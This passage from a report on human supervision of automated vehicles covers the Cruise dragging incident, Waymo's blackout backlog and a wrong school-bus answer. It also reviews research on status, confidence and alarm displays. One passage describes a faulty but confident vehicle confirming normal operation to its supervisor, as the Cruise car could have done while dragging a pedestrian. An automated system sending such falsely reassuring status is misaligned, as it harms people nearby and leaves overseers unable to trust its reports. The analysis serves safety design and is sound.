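The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of Autopilot. Drivers chose when to take over, and many presumably did so because an exit, a junction or heavy traffic was coming up, which would have drawn their eyes to the road in any car. The study also measured glances, not missed hazards. In an earlier analysis of Tesla owners, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Fridman and colleagues (2019) concluded that drivers stayed vigilant enough to handle the difficult situations they met. Both findings can be true, since drivers may look away more often and still catch common problems, but remain vulnerable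 to a rare one that develops within a few seconds, as in Tempe.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

A car with nobody on board has to classify its own accidents, and misclassifying one can make the injuries worse. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. Carrier Management (2024) summarises the engineering firm Exponent's finding that the taxi could not have predicted this. It braked slightly, hit the woman, ran over her with its left wheel and stopped.

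A Cruise car pulled forward about 20 feet with a woman underneath it when it could have stayed where it was. Its software had classified the impact as a side collision, after which the car was supposed to clear the lane. Cruise's own statement releasing the outside findings confirms both the classification and the distance.

Exponent found nothing wrong with the car's sensors. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a wide-angle camera on the left side from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. It also misjudged the car's location and did not register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. Because the car was already in that lane, pulling over would have achieved little even if the impact had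 been a side collision.

Cruise had remote assistants, but the company's investigation could not establish exactly what they saw that evening, according to Fortune (2024), so their role in the accident is unclear. The car had classified the collision and begun to pull over by itself, and an assistant who joined at that moment would have had only seconds to understand the scene and stop the car. If the screen had shown a side collision, matching the software's classification, the assistant would have had less reason to hurry. A safer design would keep the car still after any impact with a person until someone had looked underneath or around it, even though this would sometimes block a lane unnecessarily.

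The car's recordings showed what its software had misread. On 3 October, Cruise shared video of the accident with officials, including the mayor's office. But in early communications with some regulators, the company said the car had stopped after hitting the woman and did not disclose that it had dragged her, according to documents described by Fortune (2024).

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm found that in several meetings with officials, staff had played, or tried to play, a video showing the car pull forward. Connection problems kept some officials from seeing that part, and the staff did not mention it aloud. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes the firm's conclusion that the evidence reviewed did not establish an intention to mislead. California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave a different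 account of the video, saying the one it saw covered only part of the accident, according to Luu's summary of the law firm's report. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

Cruise's account served as a status report for the regulators. They had only a frozen video and a description of a car that had stopped, so they could not tell that anything was missing. Better software might have prevented the dragging, but the account would still have been incomplete unless Cruise had handed over the full recording and described it in writing.

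### The San Francisco blackout

The cases so far each involved a single vehicle, but on 20 December 2025 many of Waymo's cars in San Francisco needed the same kind of help at once. A power cut affected nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding, and it waits until someone answers. The most detailed account is Waymo's own filing to the state regulator (Waymo, 2026).

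From about noon, the cars handled dark traffic signals without notable problems. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, and answers took longer. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began parking or recalling cars more quickly.

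Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time operating in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, so at most 63 ended with someone retrieving it. Waymo says the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that it cannot always tell whether a car needed the help it received.

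Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Most crossings evidently went well, and many of the requests may have been to confirm a decision that was already correct. Each request was reasonable, since a wrong decision at a dark intersection could cause a crash, but trouble arose because so many cars were uncertain about the same thing.

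Such a queue can grow quickly from a small shortage of assistants. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 77 requests arrive each minute and the assistants can answer 70. The backlog grows by seven a minute even though the assistants are working at full speed. After 20 minutes, 140 cars are waiting and a new request takes two minutes to reach an assistant. After 55 minutes, the time between the surge and the suspension of service, 385 cars are waiting and the delay is five and a half minutes. A real queue would eventually grow more slowly, because cars already waiting send no new requests, but by then they would be blocking the streets.

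At least three of the cars also got in the way of emergency services, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the electrical fire that had started the blackout. Firefighters had presumably been called to that fire well before 5 p.m., so the backlog may not explain the obstruction there. Waymo told the city that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, which a fire crew would use to get a car moved.

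Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" and said that it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. Managers could have suspended the service earlier or kept more assistants available. But the cars' software also contributed, because its rule that a car wait for confirmation made hundreds of cars depend on the same small group of people.

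The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed another problem in pictures of the event, where some robotaxis were blocking others. Writing for Stanford CIS, he suggested that clearing such a jam might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent. Even if an assistant correctly answers the first request in the queue, that car may still be blocked by others.

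Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Staff can also now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The alert fills a gap in the original reports. Each car had reported its own uncertainty accurately, but no single car could report that the whole fleet was about to overwhelm its assistants. The regional mark does more to prevent a repeat because it reduces the assistants' workload, while the alert only tells staff that requests are rising. But if staff marked the wrong area, or left the mark in place after the power returned, cars might proceed where they should have asked an assistant.

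### A wrong answer about a school bus

An empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, received a wrong answer, whereas the cars in the blackout had waited too long for one. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. The Waymo car, coming the other way, stopped as Texas law requires. The preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describe what happened next.

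A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. It hit nobody. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the car.

None of the usual failures of supervision fits this case well. The car detected the bus, stopped, and sent a clear, relevant question, and a person looked at it and replied. The findings show no sign of a false status or a long queue. The car was safest before it asked for help, and the person's answer made it less cautious.

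The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause or explained why the agent answered "No". The video may have been unclear or late, or the agent may have looked at the wrong part of it. Drivers were passing the bus, which may have suggested to the agent that its signals were off. The question also had two parts, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could have meant either that it was some other vehicle or that the signals were off. Depending on the explanation, the video link, the training or the wording of the question would need to change.

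The mistaken "No" sent an empty car past children who might have been crossing, whereas a mistaken "Yes" would have kept it waiting a little longer. A system could therefore accept one person's "Yes" but require a second person to confirm a "No". However, two people watching the same poor video might make the same mistake, and every second opinion would take staff away from other requests.

Waymo's earlier trouble with school buses had a different cause from this incident. In its recall report, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that some cars had stopped or slowed for a bus and then set off again because the software calculated that they might be in the bus's way. The mistake came from an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The report does not mention remote assistants. Waymo knew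 of 12 citations and no collisions, and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025.

The Austin agent's answer came eight weeks after that update. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents under review had happened after Waymo completed it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo said it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. Chen reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) that NHTSA had yet to identify the causes of the later incidents.

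One confirmed wrong answer is not enough to estimate an error rate, but it affects how to read the later incidents. If a car passed a bus because its software decided to move, engineers need to correct the driving software. But that correction would not prevent the error if the car had stopped correctly and then moved because an assistant told it to.

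## Displays of status, reasons and confidence

Unlike the remote agent in Austin, who received a question that specified what to look for, a supervisor most of the time has only displays that stay on the screen whether or not anything is wrong. These may show a status colour, a reason for the vehicle's behaviour, a timer, a planned path, a confidence value, the age of the data, or evidence from outside the driving software, and each can expose some errors while hiding others.

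### What a supervisor can check

A status colour helps a supervisor find one vehicle among many, but people may think it means more than its designers intended. In the Coventry experiment, green meant only that a car was not stopped, so a car driving steadily down the wrong lane would have had a green border. Bogg and Birrell designed about 68% of stops to trigger amber, which made it too common to identify trouble by itself.

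A stated reason is more specific. If a taxi reports a delivery van in its lane, the supervisor knows where to look and what should be there. But someone who expects a van may accept a blurry shape as one. Displays that answer questions may add to this problem. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) tested LLaVA, a general model that answers questions about images, on five driving scenes. Its explanations seemed correct when the questions were ordinary, but it gave false ones when a question assumed something false, such as a left turn when the car was turning right. LLaVA had no part in the driving, but an operator who asks a car why it stopped for a pedestrian could similarly get an explanation even if there was no pedestrian.

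A timer is harder to fool, because it requires only the knowledge that the car is not moving. It shows whether a stated reason still fits. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 98% of stops reported as passenger pickups are genuine, that 95% of genuine pickups end within 90 seconds, and that a faulty car stays where it is. The chance of a fault is 2% when the stop begins. If the car is still there after 90 seconds, the chance is

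0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 29%.

A supervisor can draw this conclusion only if they know how long pickups usually take, so showing the usual duration beside the elapsed time would help. Such a timer does not indicate whether a car is moving in the wrong direction.

Displaying the planned path lets the supervisor object before the vehicle acts. *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that in Germany and Switzerland, when a car has brought itself to a safe stop and needs help to resume, the remote operator is legally required to check the manoeuvres it proposes, then accept one or choose between variants. But a plan that is safe in the car's model of the road can be dangerous if the model is wrong, and having several variants is little protection if the software calculated them all from the same wrong map.

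The age of the data shows whether the other displays still apply, provided that the designer measures it from the right event. The Royal Majesty's displayed position kept updating without satellite fixes while the ship drifted, so a label reading "updated 1 second ago" would have been accurate but falsely reassuring until the ship ran aground. A label showing the time since the last satellite fix would have exposed the fault, because it would have read more than 33 hours by then. Each channel also needs its own age label, because live video can appear next to an old position.

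Displays of independent evidence are the only ones in this group that can contradict the driving software. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a design with a separate monitoring system on board the car and a control centre that receives camera images and lidar data. An operator there could notice a solid object in the lidar data that is missing from the software's list of obstacles. But if the separate monitor and the driving software share a dirty camera, both can make the same mistake, and their agreement will make the operator more confident in a wrong report.

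### Messages that led drivers to watch the road less

*Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019) found that people paid less attention to a vehicle when they were given information about its situation. Thirty drivers sat in a simulated car that drove itself at 70 mph but could not steer around a vehicle stopped in its lane. Each driver completed three drives of about ten minutes while searching for a letter Q among Os on a touchscreen.

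On one drive, the car gave no messages. On another, a voice announced "Stopped vehicle ahead" five seconds before the car would reach the vehicle. On the remaining drive, the announcement came at 6.5 seconds and was followed at five seconds by "Take control now" if the vehicle was in the driver's lane or "No action needed" if it was in the other lane.

| | No message | Status update | Status update and suggested action |
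|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-reported trust** | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| **Share of time looking at the road** | 18.0% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| **Time to take control after the stopped vehicle appeared** | 9.1 s | 8.0 s | 9.9 s |
| **Distance from it when changing lane** | 97 m | 130 m | 85 m |

Status updates, with or without a suggested action, raised trust significantly and reduced the time drivers spent looking at the road by almost a third. Adding a suggested action made no significant difference to either result, but it made drivers take control later and closer to the stopped vehicle.

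Petersen and colleagues wanted drivers to be able to concentrate on other work, so they counted less monitoring as a sign of trust. Their scoring also encouraged drivers to monitor less. Drivers earned a point for each completed search and lost points only for getting within 76 metres of a stopped vehicle, colliding or triggering the emergency brakes, and the highest scorers won cash. All the messages were correct, so it was sensible for drivers to search for Qs until they heard the voice, in effect relying on silence to mean that they did not need to look up.

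The timing suggests that drivers relied heavily on the instruction. It played about nine seconds after the stopped vehicle appeared, and on average drivers took control less than a second later. They changed lanes with 85 metres to spare, which is 2.7 seconds at 70 mph. A wrong "No action needed" could have used up most of that margin, although the simulated car would have braked as a last resort.

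The paper also reports that the suggested action improved situation awareness, but this result is less reliable. Applying the paper's formula for the overall score to its published averages gives 5.1 for the drives without messages and 4.7 for those with a suggested action, but the reported scores are 7.9 and 8.9. Either the formula or some of the figures must be wrong.

### Showing how uncertain the vehicle is

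A confidence display should have a different effect, because it can show people both when to look and when they don't need to. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed drivers an uncertain-face symbol when the automation's confidence was low. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision (the time left before impact if nothing changes). They also better understood that the system could fail, yet trusted it more.

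Helldin and colleagues (2013) used seven bars on the instrument panel to show levels of uncertainty. According to *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019), drivers with the bars spent longer looking away from the road and doing other tasks than drivers without them, but took over faster when they had to.

Kunze and colleagues then tested a finer scale on 34 drivers and tracked their eyes. The simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while the driver did a visual search task on a tablet. Fog, which can interfere with a car's sensors, varied in thickness during the drive. One group saw a beating heart on the instrument panel, and its rate rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog. The other group had no such display. The drive ended in thick fog, where the car asked the driver to take control seven seconds before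 it would hit a stopped vehicle.

| | Uncertainty display | No uncertainty display |
|---|---|---|
| **Average time to take over** | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |
| **Shortest time to collision** | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| **Strongest sideways acceleration** | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |

The difference in takeover time was not statistically significant, but the other two were. Drivers with the display had a better idea of the traffic around them and steered more gently into a larger gap. The share of time they spent looking at the road was about 22 percentage points higher in the 40 seconds of thick fog before the takeover request than in the clear period just before the fog.

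Drivers without the display did not significantly change where they looked when the fog came down, even though they could see it. At its thickest, the fog cut visibility to 91 metres, less than three seconds of travel. These drivers' trust in the car did not vary with visibility either, whereas drivers with the display trusted it less as the fog thickened. The display therefore helped people act on a danger they could already see.

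It is less clear which part of the display helped. The screen flashed red for half a second whenever the rate went up, so the flash may have drawn drivers' attention regardless of the number beside it. The display also took up drivers' attention. They looked at it for about 12% of the time before the takeover request, completed fewer searches even in clear air, and reported significantly more effort. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who watched such displays for a long time began to miss changes in them. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) examines a possible remedy, in which the head-up display where the driver is doing the other task also shows the uncertainty cue, to guide the driver's eyes back to the road.

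Helldin's drivers looked away for longer and Kunze's looked at the road more in fog, but both results are consistent with drivers using a confidence display to decide when to watch the road. That is a good strategy if the display is right. Kunze's display was always right, because the heart rate it showed followed the fog exactly and the only failure came when the rate was at its maximum. If the car had failed in clear air, with the display at 50 beats a minute, drivers would have had reason to keep searching the tablet, and the experiment does not show how many would have noticed the failure.

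More recently, *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) tested ways to tell pedestrians how sure a car was about its decision to let them cross. Displaying a confidence level worked better than changing how the car moved, and pedestrians viewed the car more positively when the displayed confidence was higher. Pedestrians have no automation to supervise, so the experiment does not replicate the driver studies. It does suggest that a displayed number can affect trust directly, which makes showing an overconfident number more dangerous than showing no number.

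A confidence display for someone watching a fleet also has to help them tell one situation from another. Besides calibration, Kunze and colleagues borrow two terms for this from the researchers Lee and See. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the system's ability, and specificity is how well that trust distinguishes between parts of the system. A single confidence figure of 90% for a whole taxi has poor specificity, because it could mean slightly reduced confidence about everything, or high confidence about everything except whether the object beside the taxi is a child.

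### Whether explanations expose wrong reports

Many studies of displays measure trust but not whether people can catch an error. Ma, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating what level of visual information inspires trust in a user*, divided 30 people into three groups, showed them ten videos of drives and asked them to imagine being in an automated car. One group had no display, another saw traffic signs and what the car detected, and the third also saw what the car would do next. The third group trusted the car most, and the reported statistic (U = 0) implies that its scores did not overlap with those of either other group. The researchers had drawn the displays to match the videos, so there were no errors for participants to find.

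*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that if advice is always right, agreeing with it is the same as doing the task well, so an experiment cannot distinguish good judgement from obedience. In a later phase of that research, the advice was correct only 60% of the time and failed in particular kinds of weather. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) uses the same error rate to test whether people notice that the advice can fail and whether they learn when it fails. Learning when it fails is more useful to a vehicle supervisor, because a supervisor who knows that a taxi misreads fog can check it in fog instead of having to check everything.

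In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car, and each experienced six silent failures. A head-up display showed one group coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected. A second group saw a green line for the car's planned path over the next three to five seconds, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. During a failure, the displays were visibly wrong. For example, a pedestrian might have no box, or the green line might run through the pedestrian.

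Showing the planned path raised trust by 15.5 points over no display, and showing the path and boxes together raised it by 20.8. The average trust score was 45.7. Drivers gave these ratings after each failure, so they trusted the car more when the display had just shown a planned path that would hit something. Boxes alone did not significantly raise trust, but they raised drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness by 0.61 points on a scale that went up to 7. Adding the path to the boxes removed most of this benefit.

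The type of display had no significant overall effect on whether drivers caught a failure and took over in time, which they did in 186 of the 218 events that the paper's summary covers. Wang and colleagues argue that displays help indirectly, by improving awareness, because drivers who reported better awareness were more likely to take over. But drivers filled in the questionnaire after each event, and having just avoided a crash may have led some to rate their awareness higher.

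With 12 people per display, the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so it could easily have missed a useful effect. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which projecting the planned path on the windscreen improved responses to silent failures. Such displays may therefore help people catch errors, but the evidence that they raise trust is much stronger, and in this experiment the trust was misplaced.

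Research on "agent transparency" covers similar questions about drones and software that act for an operator. A transparent agent shows what it is doing, why, and what it expects to do next. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) deliberately included false reports to test whether people would notice them. In some of its mission videos, a drone reported that it had detected mist when there was none. The viewers were online workers with no drone expertise and seven people with flying experience. This error was easier to check than some others because viewers could look for mist in the drone's video. The video would not have helped them check a false report about a motor's temperature.

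Experts can sometimes use such displays to find out why a system is wrong. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched software direct simulated aircraft, with a display marking the aircraft that the software considered relevant to each decision. One controller saw that the software was treating a faster aircraft behind a slower one as a risk, although the difference was only 12 knots, at which it takes five minutes to gain one nautical mile. The controller concluded that the software was too cautious. This evidence comes from think-aloud sessions in which controllers were asked to comment on the software's behaviour, not from a measured comparison. But it shows that an explanation is useful for checking when it reveals a specific input and the user can judge that input independently. The controller knew enough to do so, whereas the drivers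 who saw a smooth green line had no such training and perhaps ten seconds.

### Confirming normal operation

Bogg and Birrell instead propose that a remotely monitored car should confirm when it is performing as expected and send no message when it is unsure, so that the supervisor's own doubts prompt them to intervene. They base this on the stops where the amber border failed to appear and people intervened more often. They call the border a "double-edged sword" because it reduced needless interventions during slow but routine stops but could also discourage necessary ones.

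One objection is that a car also sends no confirmation when its link is lost or its computer freezes. A supervisor who sees no confirmation therefore cannot tell whether the car needs help with a junction or is out of contact. An assistant can give guidance to a car that needs help, but may have to send someone to find one that is out of contact.

This ambiguity is still less dangerous than relying on alerts alone, because then a vehicle that has lost its connection looks the same as a healthy one. If a missing confirmation is treated as a possible problem, the supervisor has a reason to check. That works only if old confirmations disappear from the screen promptly and the supervisor notices that one is missing. The timer made this easy to notice in the Coventry experiment, but a missing tick would be much easier to overlook among 40 moving taxis.

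A third option is for the vehicle to report when it is unsure, and for the control centre to show "no contact" when the vehicle's heartbeat messages stop arriving.

| Vehicle's condition | Alerts only | Confirm normal, silent when unsure | Confirm normal, explicit "unsure" and "no contact" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Working and confident** | Nothing | Confirmation | Confirmation |
| **Unsure** | Alert | Nothing | "Unsure" |
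| **Link lost** | Nothing | Nothing | "No contact" |
| **Faulty but confident** | Nothing | Confirmation | Confirmation |

*Trajectory Guidance* (2024) describes a remote-driving design in which a car that completely loses its network connection makes an emergency stop and informs the operator. The stop protects the people nearby, but the car cannot send a message without a network, so the control centre has to produce the "no contact" message itself.

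The control centre also needs a rule for how long to wait before showing "no contact". If each car sends a message every second and 1% are lost at random, each car will lose two in a row about once every 2.8 hours. With 43 cars, a display that reacted to two missing messages would show a false "no contact" about every four minutes. Waiting for three would reduce this to about one every six and a half hours, but add a second's delay. Real losses come in clusters, in tunnels for example, so the true numbers would be worse.

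An explicit "unsure" state seems better than silence for most fleets, because it distinguishes doubt from disconnection and can include a reason. Bogg and Birrell's results are not evidence against it, because their experiment did not compare an explicit "unsure" with silence. Their cars could already express doubt through a red border or the words "Possible Assistance Needed", and the experiment withheld only the amber border. The weakness of an explicit state is that designers must choose how much doubt should trigger it. If half the fleet is "unsure" at any moment, supervisors will learn to ignore the label, whereas silence takes none of their attention until they become curious about a particular car.

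When a vehicle is faulty but confident (the last row of the table), both designs that confirm normal operation have the same result. It is arguably worse than with alerts only, because the vehicle would actively reassure the operator. For example, the Cruise car in San Francisco could have confirmed that it was performing as expected while it dragged a pedestrian, because it was carrying out the manoeuvre its software prescribed for a side collision.

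## Alarms that operators will act on

Supervisors have to look at a status colour or a confidence value for it to be useful, so designers add alarms to interrupt them when they are looking at something else. The interruption is useful only if supervisors respond, and frequent false alarms give them a reason to stop responding.

### Compliance and reliance on silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance with an alarm from reliance on its silence. A highly compliant drone operator drops other work and looks at the gauges within seconds when an alarm sounds. An operator who relies fully on silence never looks at the gauges while the alarm is silent, which leaves more attention for other tasks.

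False alarms should mainly weaken compliance, because they show that an alarm can sound when nothing is wrong, while misses should mainly weaken reliance, because they show that a fault can occur without an alarm. The vehicle from the earlier Bayes' rule example illustrates how separate these effects are. It had faults in 1% of intervals, reported 90% of those faults and gave false alarms in 5% of healthy intervals.

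| | Alarms that are real | Silences that hide a fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Original vehicle** | 15% | 0.11% |
| **Twice as many false alarms** | 8% | 0.11% |
| **Twice as many misses** | 14% | 0.21% |

Doubling the false alarms nearly halves the chance that an alarm is real but barely changes the chance that a quiet vehicle has a problem. Doubling the misses nearly doubles that second chance and has little effect on the first. A supervisor who noticed only the false alarms would have a good reason to respond more slowly to alarms, but no reason to start checking a quiet vehicle.

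People seem to follow these two percentages, at least roughly. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) found in a meta-analysis that compliance rose with the share of alarms that were real (a regression slope of 0.74), and reliance rose with the share of silences that were correct (0.89). In Schuler's own experiment with 125 people, participants adjusted to alarms and silences separately, using feedback after each trial. A vehicle supervisor gets much less feedback, especially about silences.

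The cry-wolf effect, in which people comply less with alarms after repeated false ones, doesn't always occur. In a 2001 experiment by Meyer, students used a warning indicator in a detection task that resembled running a production process. They only partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, and kept responding to worthless ones throughout. They found these especially hard to ignore when the display combined the warning with the item they were judging. An alarm drawn beside an object on the camera view may therefore keep people responding for longer, but it may also sway their judgement of the object.

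### Drone pilots with unreliable alarms

In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) tested Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance in two experiments with 32 and 24 people, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems. When the alarm had low reliability, they were worse at detecting system failures if it gave false alarms, and worse at their other tasks if it missed failures. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were relatively independent.

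*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tracked where pilots looked during simulated drone flights. The 39 student pilots flew to a series of locations, reported what they saw there, looked for small camouflaged targets along the way, and watched four gauges for system failures. Each pilot met ten failures. One group had no alarm, another had a perfect one, and two had alarms that the researchers called 60% reliable. One of these imperfect alarms produced three false alarms and one miss, and the other produced three misses and one false alarm. The researchers told the pilots in these two groups that the alarm was imperfect and which kind of error to expect.

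| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures detected when busy** | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| **Time until first look at the gauges when busy** | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| **Share of time looking at the gauges when less busy** | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| **Targets found when less busy** | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

The times run from the alarm, or from the failure for pilots who had no alarm. After an alarm prone to false alarms sounded, busy pilots took almost as long to look at the gauges as pilots with no alarm took to look unprompted. Even after looking, they took about seven seconds longer to respond than pilots with the perfect alarm, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to checking that the alarm was real. They detected fewer than half as many failures as pilots who had no help. Yet by the paper's description,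 between two-thirds and three-quarters of the alarms they heard were genuine.

Pilots with the miss-prone alarm responded to it promptly, as Meyer's distinction predicts. But they spent more time looking at the gauges than pilots with no alarm, and still detected fewer failures when busy. They also found the fewest targets, although the differences between groups were only marginally significant (p = 0.10). Most of the statistical tests used data from about 30 pilots, seven or eight per group, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

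Pilots with an alarm prone to false alarms looked at the gauges twice as much as pilots with the perfect alarm, even though their alarm caught nearly every failure, so they could have ignored the gauges while it was quiet. This result did not fit a clean separation. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false alarms made pilots distrust the whole system.

### False alarms can damage both

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this suspicion with a more sensitive measure. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target under control while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them. Two groups each had an alarm that was correct in 60% of trials. One group's alarm caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. The other group's alarm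 gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False alarms only | Misses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′)** | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| **Response time, all failures** | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| **Response time after a real alarm** | n/a | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Misses did not reduce students' compliance with the alarm. Those whose alarm sometimes failed to sound but never sounded falsely responded to it as quickly as those with a perfect alarm. Students who had experienced false alarms took four times as long to respond but still agreed with 93% of the real alarms. They showed the cry-wolf effect by checking before they responded, not by ignoring the alarm. Their checks often failed, and they accepted 35% of the false alarms.

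False alarms also made students rely less on the alarm's silence. The alarm that gave them never missed a failure, so the students could have given the joystick all their attention until it sounded. But their average tracking error before any alarm or failure was 243, compared with 182 for students whose alarm missed failures, though this difference was not significant. The false-alarm group did do significantly worse on quiet trials than the perfect-alarm group. The report gives averages of 98 for students with no alarm and 131 for those with a perfect alarm, but it also says that the perfect alarm improved tracking, so these two figures are probably swapped.

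Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Frequent alarms may disrupt other work. False alarms are more noticeable than misses, so they may lower trust in the whole system. Or people may look at the gauge early so that they can judge the next alarm faster, but the researchers thought this less likely because these students' decisions were slower. This last explanation deserves more weight than they gave it. The alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so a student could be fairly sure one was coming. A supervisor whose vehicle gives a false alarm twice a week would not have this reason to prepare.

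The researchers concluded that false alarms harm performance more than misses do. This is true of the students' combined performance on the two tasks, but it does not mean that a vehicle's false alarms are worse than its missed faults, because leaving the gauge out of range had no serious consequences in the experiment. Evidence from cockpits also suggests that misses do more harm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a 2007 paper on traffic alerts, found that alerts prone to misses harmed pilots' performance, and that allowing four false alarms for every miss helped.

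### The 70% estimate

Wickens and Dixon reviewed earlier experiments and estimated that when a diagnostic aid's reliability falls below about 70%, people tend to do worse with it than they would alone. The results of the two experiments with 60% reliable alarms are broadly consistent with this estimate. Busy drone pilots detected more failures with no alarm than with either of the unreliable alarms, and the students with no alarm did better than the average of the two groups with unreliable alarms.

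The estimate depends on how busy people are. When the drone pilots had less to do, every group detected all the failures, and those with 60% reliable alarms responded in a little over three seconds, compared with 7.2 seconds for pilots with no alarm. A poor alarm can evidently help someone who has time to check it, but control room supervisors are likely to need alarms most when they don't have that time.

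Applying the 70% figure to rare faults is also risky. Half the trials in the student experiment contained a failure, so an alarm that never sounded would have been right only half the time. When faults are rare, such an alarm would be right most of the time, as would a status light stuck on green. Designers would do better to ask what share of alarms are real and what share of silences are correct, since people in Schuler's meta-analysis responded to those percentages.

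### The cheapest threshold

A designer who cannot improve the vehicle's sensors can still choose how much evidence should trigger an alarm. The designer can calculate the best choice using signal detection theory, in which the evidence is a single number x, such as the disagreement between two sensors, and the alarm sounds when x exceeds a threshold. In the standard version, x follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 when the vehicle is healthy or d′ when it has a fault. A larger d′ makes the two conditions easier to tell apart.

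An alarm is worthwhile when the expected loss from staying silent is greater than the expected loss from sounding. Rearranging that condition gives the optimal likelihood ratio, β:

β = [P(healthy) / P(fault)] × [(cost of false alarm + value of correct silence) / (cost of miss + value of correct alarm)]

The evidence must be at least β times as likely with a fault as without one before the alarm should sound. The corresponding threshold is

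x = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

Suppose that 1% of intervals contain a fault, a miss costs 200 times as much as a false alarm, correct responses earn nothing, and d′ is 2. Then

β = (0.99 / 0.01) × (1 / 200) = 0.495

x = 2/2 + ln(0.495)/2 ≈ 0.65

At this threshold, the alarm sounds for about 91% of faults and in about 26% of healthy intervals. Over 10,000 intervals, it catches 91 of the 100 faults and gives 2,558 false alarms, so only about 3.4% of its alarms are real. Even so, no other threshold would do less harm overall. This one gives about 28 false alarms for each fault it catches, and missing that fault would do as much harm as 200 false alarms.

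If better sensors raised d′ to 3, the optimal threshold would catch 96% of faults, but only about 8.6% of alarms would be real. When faults are this rare, even a low rate of false alarms in healthy intervals can produce far more false alarms than real ones. A single reliability figure can also be misleading. With d′ at 2, the alarm is right in 74% of intervals, which is above the 70% mark, but 29 of every 30 alarms are false.

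### A machine alone and a machine with a person

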